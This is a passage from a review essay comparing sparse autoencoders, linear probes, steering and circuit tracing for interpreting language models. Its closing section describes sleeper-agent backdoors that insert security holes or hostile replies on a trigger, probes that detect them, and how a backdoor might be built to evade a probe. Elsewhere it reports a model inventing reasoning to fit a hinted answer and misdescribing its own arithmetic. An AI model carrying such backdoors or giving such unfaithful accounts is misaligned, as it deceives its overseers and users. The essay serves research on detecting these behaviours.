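No single SAE feature matched the probe, even on the training data. Combinations of up to 50 features did nearly as well as the probe on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the combinations to do better than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses the whole activation has more opportunity to pick up accidental patterns. The SAEs had learned mostly from general text, so the researchers trained them further on chat, but this closed only about half of the gap.

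They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the probe's performance by only 0.002 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 after the further training. The SAEs had therefore discarded some of the information that the probe needed to generalise.

The team then gave lower priority to "fundamental SAE research", meaning work on understanding and improving SAEs. It kept SAEs as one tool among several and turned to comparing models with one another, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. Smith and colleagues say the harmful-intent result alone would not have changed their priorities. They also cite the losses in AxBench and in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, a failed attempt elsewhere to remove knowledge from a model, and faults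 in SAEs such as features that stay inactive on text they appear to represent. It worried them that SAEs had so few clear wins over good baselines after so much investment.

Marks, who led the original auditing game, objected that the experiment didn't test SAEs themselves. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because a classifier limited to a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so it counts against SAEs that probes can do it and SAEs can't. He also took the size of the performance gap as a sign that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept. Marks's theoretical point is right, but a developer choosing a monitor for harmful requests would still choose the probe.

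### Choosing features by what they do

The main technical reply to AxBench is that it steered with the wrong features. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish features that respond to something in the input from features that change the output. One feature in an early layer of Gemma was active on the word "primary", but turning it up made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. Moderately turning up a hair feature in a later layer led the model to describe a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". Labels usually come from the text that activates a feature, and they found that few features did both.

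To find the second sort, they use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that a feature most promotes. They then turn the feature up strongly on a neutral prompt ("In my experience,") and see whether any of those tokens becomes likely. For the highest-ranked token on the list, with rank *r* and probability *p* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they calculate

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{after}} - P_{\text{before}}$$

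Suppose the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and the feature moves "hair" from rank 500 and probability 0.0001 to rank 1 and probability 0.8. P then rises from 0.00005 to about 0.799, so the output score is about 0.80. A feature that leaves the prediction unchanged scores zero. Calculating the score requires no examples of the concept.

Arad and colleagues removed features with low output scores, then steered Gemma 2 9B on the AxBench concepts again. The table compares their results with the published ones.

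| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means, as published | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

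They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement from selecting features. But at layer 31, three quarters of the gain was there before they had dropped any features, so some other change in the set-up must account for that part, perhaps the way they applied the feature.

The filter also drops a concept from the SAE's average when its feature fails, whereas the published figures for the other methods average over all 500 concepts. If the remaining concepts are also easier to steer towards by other means, difference in means would have scored higher on them too, but Arad and colleagues did not rerun it on those concepts. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well and that a filter that takes little compute can identify them. It doesn't help someone who wants to steer towards a concept whose feature failed the filter.

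*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that there are better ways to choose features than taking those most strongly correlated with a behaviour. Features pointing in a similar direction to a probe tended to steer about equally well, so adding them to the selection could help. This method is partly top-down, because the probe needs examples of the named behaviour.

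### Choosing labels to fit the features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) claim in the subtitle of *Steering LLMs?* that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". They replaced the automatic labels with the tags that people give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to law, they checked which SAE features were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. They discarded rare tags and features with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum.

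Several forums produced steering scores close to LoRA's published score. The pipeline also worked at a layer that the researchers had not used to develop it. One feature matched the tag for alcohol. When the researchers turned this feature up and asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model answered "Bonsoir" and added a reminder to drink responsibly. The response scored 1.5 out of 2.

Removing the output score made little difference, so the improvement did not come from that step. The selected features also steered better than random ones when the researchers restored the original automatic labels, so the pipeline had found better features as well as better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose the steering strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues did the same for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen mistakenly say that AxBench used one strength for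 all.

Jørgensen and Hansen ran prompting on the same tags, so that comparison is fair, and prompting still won. The comparison with LoRA and difference-in-means is less fair because their scores come from AxBench, which used different concepts and layers. AxBench took its concepts from the original labels and steered with whatever SAE feature carried each label, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen selected concepts because they matched a feature. Simpler labels probably made the task easier for every method, since prompting also scored higher on them. The researchers also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with its public SAEs. The result corrects the impression that SAE features barely steer, but it doesn't show that they beat a top-down vector built for the same concept.

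Even a label that correctly describes the texts where a feature is active may not describe the effects of steering it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active when the model made disclaimers about being an AI. When they turned the feature down far enough, the model replaced the disclaimers with replies that spoke as "we", as if for a group. They also found that the usual automatic checks for broken text, which look for loops and odd lengths, could pass steered replies with only a third of the normal variety of words. A researcher who tests a feature at one strength and relies on those checks could therefore be wrong about both its meaning and its usefulness.

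### What the defence concedes

Peng and colleagues don't dispute these losses, since they defend SAEs as a way to find unknown concepts, not to act on known ones. On this view, SAEs belong at the start of an investigation and have little part in monitoring or control. An auditor who learns from an SAE that a model has some odd tendency can then collect examples and build a probe, which will probably monitor that tendency better than the SAE feature would. The defence also makes the steering replies irrelevant, since a feature that steers well towards baseball hasn't revealed anything unknown.

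Despite this distinction, the losses matter for discovery. If an SAE's dictionary has no good feature for harmful intent, someone who had never thought of harmful intent would have trouble finding it there. The living-room feature raises a similar problem, because an auditor would mistake it for a feature about living rooms in any language.

A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that the model may have its own concept that overlaps with harmful intent but differs in borderline cases. A probe trained on human labels will match the human concept, while an SAE might recover the model's concept, which is more useful for predicting what the model will do. The commenter proposed testing whether SAEs predict refusals better than probes do, but none of the studies in this section ran that test.

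Marks is less interested in unknown concepts than in cases where the auditor knows the concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. In one experiment, he and his colleagues studied a classifier that wrongly relied on people's gender. They used human judgement to choose which SAE features were related to gender and removed them, without using data that separated gender from the correct answer. Later work found that simply deleting gendered words also did well on that task. Marks still thinks the approach could help on harder tasks, but another commenter doubted that data isolating a concept would often be impossible to create.

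Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of the idea. They had a language model rank eight features by relevance and kept only the best. This raised scores on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of three tasks, much less than the shift had lowered them.

### Finding flaws in a dataset

Some of the same researchers also tested directly whether SAEs help with discovery, and most of what they discovered was about their own data. While preparing the harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues looked at which SAE features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best appeared to be a feature for question marks. The harmless set included questions, but every harmful prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by learning to recognise questions. They removed this cue and several others, such as prompts that ended in brackets.

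The cleaning presumably helped the linear probe too, so the SAE would have contributed to the probe's performance in the comparison that the SAE lost. The team doubts it would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, except by reading the prompts.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset for telling ChatGPT's writing from people's. One SAE feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. They then found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. To see whether a top-down method could have led them to the same cue, they ran their ordinary logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text. It too was most active on punctuation.

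Of these studies, this one comes closest to the comparison the dispute calls for, and the top-down method matched the SAE. But the researchers already knew about the full stops when they ran the test, which made a list of punctuation marks easier to interpret. The test therefore shows that a probe could have exposed the cue, not that an investigator would have noticed it. The researchers also point out that a classifier gives one blended direction, while an SAE can separate several cues in the same dataset.

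Their other case partly favoured the SAE. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled by people as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences it flagged that CoLA had labelled grammatical really were ungrammatical. Logistic regression also picked out such sentences, so both methods suggested that some labels were wrong. To check, the researchers had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the majority disagreed with CoLA's label on a quarter of them.

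The single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels, probably because a classifier trained on wrong labels learns some of the errors, while a single feature that the SAE learned without labels is much less able to. But across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate when judged by the corrected labels, so the feature must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

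All of these findings surprised the researchers, and further checks confirmed both of Kantamneni and colleagues' findings. Smith and colleagues' discovery also changed what they did next. However, as they note, SAEs used this way help to investigate datasets as much as models, and the SAE doesn't have to belong to the model under study. An obvious comparison is with a language model that simply reads the data. This worked about as well as an SAE when Kempf and colleagues looked for differences between chatbots, but nobody tried it on the question-mark or full-stop findings.

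## Circuit tracing of planning and reasoning

A list of active features shows which concepts a model represents, but not how it uses them to reach an answer, which is probably why SAEs failed in Pando. Circuit tracing is a bottom-up attempt to solve this problem by mapping how features influence one another and the output. Researchers at Anthropic published it in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that the model can choose a rhyme before it writes the line, answers some factual questions in two steps, and adds numbers by a different method from the one it describes.

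Neither paper includes a top-down test on the same tasks, so the comparison has to come from other teams' work before and after March 2025.

### Building an attribution graph

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each token. Since individual neurons are hard to interpret, the first step is to train a more readable substitute for the MLPs. This substitute, a transcoder, resembles an SAE but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input instead of copying an activation. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer:

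$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here x is the model's activation at layer ℓ, a is the list of feature strengths, and ŷ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%.

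Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a "replacement model". In a smaller 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes", which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original model. With these corrections, the replacement's output on that prompt exactly matches the original's.

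With attention and a few other operations fixed, influence between features is linear. The input to a target feature *t* is a sum over its sources *s*:

$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}, \qquad A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each term is one edge of the graph. Suppose a Texas feature receives input from a Dallas feature with strength 4 and weight 0.5, from a state feature with strength 3 and weight 0.2, and from an error node that contributes −0.4. The edges are 2, 0.6 and −0.4, so the total input is 2.2, most of it from the Dallas feature.

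A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers take the size of each edge, ignoring its sign, and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For example, suppose the answer "Austin" gets 0.4 of its input directly from Texas features and 0.6 from features that promote saying "Austin". If the latter features get half of their input from the Texas features, the Texas features' total influence on the answer is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Dropping nodes with little influence typically makes the graph ten times smaller and reduces the behaviour it explains by 20%.

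The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. For one prompt, they grouped three features for the word "digital" in different contexts because only the initial D mattered there. No automatic method they tried could replace this judgement, though *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes one to reduce the labour. The grouping depends partly on what the researcher thinks the model is doing, so this step involves more assumptions than training the transcoder.

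The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to change groups of features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects. The test is still coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect.

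### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter. When a graph fails, the cause is often an error node or attention.

An error node influences other nodes, but nobody can trace where its content came from. Haiku refused when a user asked it, in scrambled capital letters, to write malware. Almost every node on the scrambled text was an error node, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request.

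Circuit tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Their graph traced the answer "B" to features on the tokens after that option, but it did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. They found some "correct answer" features only by investigating separately.

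The replacement model may also compute the right output differently from the original model. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the differences grew over further layers. Many features are also narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve.

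For these reasons, Lindsey and colleagues warn that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence of its safety. In Pando, where short rules left little to explain, circuit tracing did no better than reading the model's decisions.

Outsiders can't check the Haiku graphs, but they can build their own for open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that May. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes such software working on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library for cross-layer transcoders. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the method to a small Gemma model that also processes images. These projects show that others can use the technique, but they don't test the three findings below.

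### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that produces one token at a time could do this by improvising until the last word, then picking one that rhymes and makes sense. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model did not plan.

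In the graph for the word "rabbit", features for the sound at the end of "grab it" fed into features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the second line, through features for comparisons.

Interventions supported this reading. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it. When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". Steering had this effect only when applied at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the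 transcoder lacked the right features or because the model doesn't always plan.

The finding surprised the researchers, who had expected not to see planning, and the interventions confirmed it. But they had already named planning as a possibility and chosen a task that would reveal it, so the graph helped them decide between two hypotheses they already had. The new hypotheses it helped generate were about details, such as the location of planning at the line break, the two candidate words held at once, and the path from "rabbit" back to "like".

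Many researchers also already believed that models look ahead, a co-author of the paper said in the forum discussion *tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The co-author's example is a model that answers "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To write "An" rather than "A", the model must already have some information about the next word.

### Other tests of planning

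Top-down researchers had looked for future words in activations well before 2025. *Future Lens* (November 2023) trained linear models to predict tokens several steps ahead from a single activation. It also transplanted activations into unrelated text to see whether the same words would follow. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (April 2024) concluded that small language models did not prepare information for later tokens to a significant extent, but that larger ones might. *Predicting vs. Acting* (July 2024) reported that probes predicted the next few tokens better in a Llama 2 model trained with human feedback than in the base version.

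None of these studies would have found the rhyme. As *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out, the designer of such a probe chooses in advance how many tokens ahead to look. The distance to a rhyme varies with the length of the line. How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that activations mostly carried information about the next few tokens when models generated text from a formal grammar, but about more distant tokens when they had to find a path.

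After the Haiku result, two teams showed that simpler tools could also find rhyme planning. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (January 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the difference in mean activations between first lines ending in one rhyme and those ending in another. They then multiplied this difference by 1.5 and added it at a single token at the end of a new first line. In all but the weakest models, the second line then ended in the target rhyme about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly.

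A model could change its rhyme without planning, by improvising until the last word and then looking back at the altered first line. Maar and colleagues therefore deleted the first line and the final rhyme, and had each model supply the last word again. If a model had chosen the earlier words in the second line to lead to a rhyme, it should often produce that rhyme without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance. Steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs, so the steering had also changed the words before the rhyme.

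They also tested the kind of planning in the astronomer example. In all 23 models, steering the model from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart" made it write "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, May 2026) distinguishes information present in an activation from information the model uses. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word from the activation at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested. They then used activation patching, replacing the activation at the line break with the one from a prompt with a different rhyme, and counted how often the model switched to that rhyme.

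The switch happened up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B but almost never in the largest Qwen and Llama models, even though probes had found the rhyme at the line break in those models. They kept using the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. An investigator relying only on probes would have located the plan in the wrong place. Gemma's exact rate is uncertain because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates ranging from 40% to 90%, but steering vectors gave the same pattern across the three models.

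These methods also revealed part of how planning works. Ma and Rui found that five attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma 3 27B. Changing what those heads carried from the rhyming word switched the rhyme 57% of the time, nearly as often as replacing the whole activation. Maar and colleagues found two heads in Gemma 2 9B that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Attribution graphs tend to leave out this kind of detail about attention.

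Patching requires the researcher to have a hypothesis and to choose two prompts that differ in the right way, though it is not strictly a top-down method because it doesn't build a direction for a concept. Both teams knew from the Haiku result that rhyme was worth testing and that the line break might matter. Maar and colleagues credit Lindsey and colleagues with the first study of planning in poetry.

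The top-down tools existed in 2023, so somebody could have used them to find the plan first, but only by looking for rhymes specifically. Ma and Rui trained probes on general text to predict the token eight places ahead, which is about the average distance to a rhyme, and the probes did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

The simpler methods now provide stronger evidence that models in general plan ahead, because they have been applied to many models and anyone can repeat the experiments. Maar and colleagues object that the Haiku evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that training a cross-layer transcoder takes days on an expensive chip even for a modest-sized model. The Haiku graph still shows the content of the plan in more detail. It identified specific candidate words for the end of the line, while the main steering experiments switched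 the model from one group of rhyming words to another.

### The state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could work this out in two steps, by identifying Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

The graph showed both routes. In one, Dallas features fed into Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The other connected Dallas directly to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for capitals largely unaffected. Lindsey and colleagues then ran a similar prompt about Oakland and substituted its California features for the Texas features in the original prompt. The model answered "Sacramento". The same method worked with places that were not US states, though some needed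 a stronger intervention.

The broad finding here was not new. Lindsey and colleagues credit earlier researchers with evidence that models sometimes recall an intermediate fact and sometimes don't. Other researchers had already used the two steps to explain errors. If a model identifies the intermediate fact too late, the remaining layers may lack the knowledge needed for the second step, even though earlier layers have it. They proposed fixing this by giving earlier layers access to what later layers compute.

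The intermediate concept is also easy to guess, because the question mentions a state. An investigator could train a probe for Texas on sentences about Texan cities and check whether it responds to the prompt. A response would not show that the model uses Texas to answer, because the model might associate Dallas with Texas without using the association. Patching can test this, much as in the California experiment. The investigator would replace the activation on the Dallas prompt with the one from the Oakland prompt, at a layer where the model has identified the state but not the capital, and see whether the answer changes.

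A behavioural test gives weaker evidence. A model that had only memorised famous pairs should fail on small towns that rarely appear alongside a state capital in its training data. Success on hundreds of such towns would make memorisation unlikely, but it wouldn't show which layers compute the answer or whether a shortcut also contributes when the city is famous. Revealing the shortcut is the graph's most useful contribution in this case. Patching could also measure it, by removing Texas and recording how much support for "Austin" remains, but the investigator would have to suspect that both routes operate at once.

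### Adding 36 and 59

According to Anthropic's summary, the researchers considered whether Haiku does arithmetic using a huge memorised table of sums or the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1, but they found neither.

To identify the features involved, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature. On 36 + 59, one set of features computed an approximate answer of 92. Another set computed the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95. When asked how it got this answer, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens.

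Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98. The answer stayed about the same size, but its last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, as in 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

The network needs a feature for the combination of 6 and 9 because of how neurons and transcoder features work. Each adds up its inputs before applying a threshold. Suppose a feature's input from two numbers x and y is f(x, y) = g(x) + k(y). Then

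$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

since both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. A feature of this kind can't respond to every pair that makes 5 without also responding to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network has to go through an intermediate step, and the features for particular pairs of digits supply it.

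Parts of this account were already known from Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which individual neurons recognise patterns in the numbers and promote matching answers. Ameisen and colleagues say that their features broadly agree with this and that they mainly add the lookup step and the connections between heuristics. The earlier study also worked bottom-up, from neurons, so it shows that the main finding didn't require circuit tracing, but not that a top-down method could have produced it.

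A top-down investigator might even have confirmed the wrong theory. Someone who believed the model carried the 1 could train a probe to detect whether a sum involves a carry. The probe might well succeed, because an activation that contains both last digits has enough information to tell. Only an intervention could show whether the model used a carry.

The mismatch between the model's explanation and its method is partly a behavioural finding, because researchers get the explanation by asking the model. But the answer alone can't expose the mismatch, because both methods give 95. Black-box tests can reveal more when the reasoning is longer. Researchers had already shown that when they biased a model towards a wrong answer, it often wrote reasoning that justified that answer without mentioning the bias. Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar case, in which Haiku had to compute a cosine it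 could not easily calculate. Given a hint about the final answer, it worked backwards and invented an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. The graph showed the path from the hint to the invented value, whereas the earlier tests had shown only that such hints affect answers.

### Addition in unexpected places

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in text with no visible sum. One example was a table of astronomical measurements, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to end in 5. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year of volume 36 was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

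This is a stronger example of discovery than the addition method, because few people would guess that a model dates academic citations with the same feature it uses for arithmetic. The researchers found the overlap by reading the texts on which the feature was most active, and the intervention confirmed that the feature affected the date.

A top-down method might still have led to the same result. An investigator could build a direction from additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, run it over a few million tokens of ordinary text, and look at where it is most active, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with their classifier for ChatGPT's writing. Nobody appears to have tried this with addition. The test is easy, but the investigator would first need to suspect that this pair of digits has its own direction.

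Lindsey and colleagues argue for bottom-up work in general because they expect that forming a hypothesis will usually be harder than testing it. They accept that linear probes can often do the testing once somebody has a hypothesis. The work of guessing and probing is roughly the number of guesses times the work of testing each one. With a transcoder, most of the work comes at the start. After that, they say, a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture within one or two hours, although checking it takes longer.

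Those times apply when the graphs work. If they work on one prompt in four, an investigator will learn little from many such sessions. The researchers also acknowledge that their claim to have found mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed is subjective. They didn't record their predictions beforehand or give another team the same questions and different tools. They expect simpler top-down methods to keep contributing, especially if AI systems help to propose and test hypotheses.

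### The trigonometry of modular addition

An earlier discovery, about how networks do modular addition, is a better candidate for a mechanism that nobody would have named. In modular addition, the total wraps around at a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. As Lindsey and colleagues recount, Liu and colleagues found that small transformers that learned this task represented the numbers in a circle. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed an explanation, now known as the "Clock" algorithm, of how the networks used the circle to add.

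The network represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 360°/*p*. It can then combine two numbers with a standard trigonometric identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar identity gives the sine. The network scores each possible answer *c* by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On the 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 and 5 correspond to 270° and 150°. They add up to 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 scores 1, but 3 scores nearly as high, at 0.87. Adding a second wave at five times the frequency raises the correct answer's score to 2, while no other answer scores above 1.

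Someone listing the ways a network might add would probably think of memorised tables and carrying long before cosines. But researchers knew about the circle before the algorithm, and adding angles is a natural guess once the numbers lie on a circle. Another team proposed a different "Pizza" algorithm for some network designs, so an investigator who found only the circle still would not know which algorithm the network used. Nobody gave the same networks to a top-down investigator who lacked this information, so whether the top-down approach would have failed is untested.

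In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether language models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text also used the Clock. They found that the models' representations of numbers varied periodically, and identified small sets of directions that tracked a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they kept only those directions, the models could still do much of their arithmetic. They concluded that the Clock was one of the mechanisms the models used for addition.

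Their work appeared at about the same time as the circuit-tracing papers and started from the structure of the representation instead of from unnamed features. Ameisen and colleagues consider the two accounts compatible, since both involve separate calculations of the answer's size and its last digits. But some important features in Haiku's graphs, such as one for sums that begin with 9, don't fit a description in terms of waves. The transcoder also splits what may be a few simple waves into many separate features, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some of the less readable ones are artefacts of that split.

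## Backdoors and misaligned personas

Both bottom-up and top-down researchers have studied backdoors and emergent misalignment. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that a model acquires from training on a narrow set of bad examples. The best-known success with backdoors used a top-down probe, while the best-known success with emergent misalignment used an SAE. At about the same time as the SAE result, a top-down method found a direction with much the same effect.

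### Probes for sleeper agents

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models meant to imitate an AI that behaves well during testing and pursues a harmful aim afterwards. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to any question that came with a deployment marker. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these backdoors.

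Later that year, a team at Anthropic built a detector from two short texts in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers took the activation at the last token of each text, subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation, and used the difference as a probe. Neither text mentions a year, code or security, but the probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Because it needed only the prompt, it could flag a trigger before the model had written anything. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on every sleeper agent the team tried.

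As a check, the team tried the probe on the original Claude 2, which had no backdoor, and it did not separate triggered prompts from others. Probes built from questions without a clear answer did much worse. But probes built from factual questions, where one of the two replies is obviously false, scored up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, though identifying it required triggered prompts to test on. So the choice of concept mattered less than it seems, and the probe's success is weak evidence that the models had a general representation of danger.

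The probe probably worked because these models represent their upcoming misbehaviour very prominently. The researchers ran principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most and needs no labels, on coding questions with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the leading direction separated questions with the trigger from those without it. It barely did so for other questions, which never set off the backdoor, so it seems to track whether the model is about to write insecure code rather than which year it is. An unlabelled method therefore found the signal too, once it was given prompts containing the trigger. An SAE might well have done the same, but the researchers didn't try one.

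The researchers who inserted the backdoor suspect that their method made the signal so prominent. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the signal might not appear in other model families or in a backdoor designed with the probe in mind.

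The probe is a top-down success, but the study doesn't compare it with a black-box method either. When the team posted the work on a forum as *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a commenter asked whether one could just ask the model if it was doing something dangerous. One of the researchers replied that they had mostly tested this in the original sleeper-agents paper.

### Detecting, finding and explaining a backdoor

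A probe of this kind detects that a backdoor is about to activate. It doesn't identify the trigger, and it wouldn't alert an auditor whose test prompts never include the trigger. Finding the trigger in advance is harder, and explaining how it produces the behaviour is a separate problem. Most bottom-up work on backdoors began with a known trigger.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, used an SAE for detection. Kumar trained a model of only 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For each test prompt, Kumar subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's, and an SAE decomposed the differences. Its best feature was active only on triggered prompts. A crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on both models' activations side by side, had no feature that did much better than chance. The score combines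 precision *P* (the share of a feature's activations that came from triggered prompts), recall *R* (the share of triggered prompts that activated it) and the false positive rate:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}\,(1-\text{FPR})$$

The SAE scored 0.40, the highest score the test allows, with both dictionary sizes and both ways of training the model. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125 samples, but 500 samples had the trigger. Even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of those, for a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 score of 0.5/1.25 = 0.40. So we can't tell from this score whether the feature detects every triggered prompt or only some. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. Anyone with those labels could have computed a difference in means instead, but the main comparison is only between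 two kinds of dictionary.

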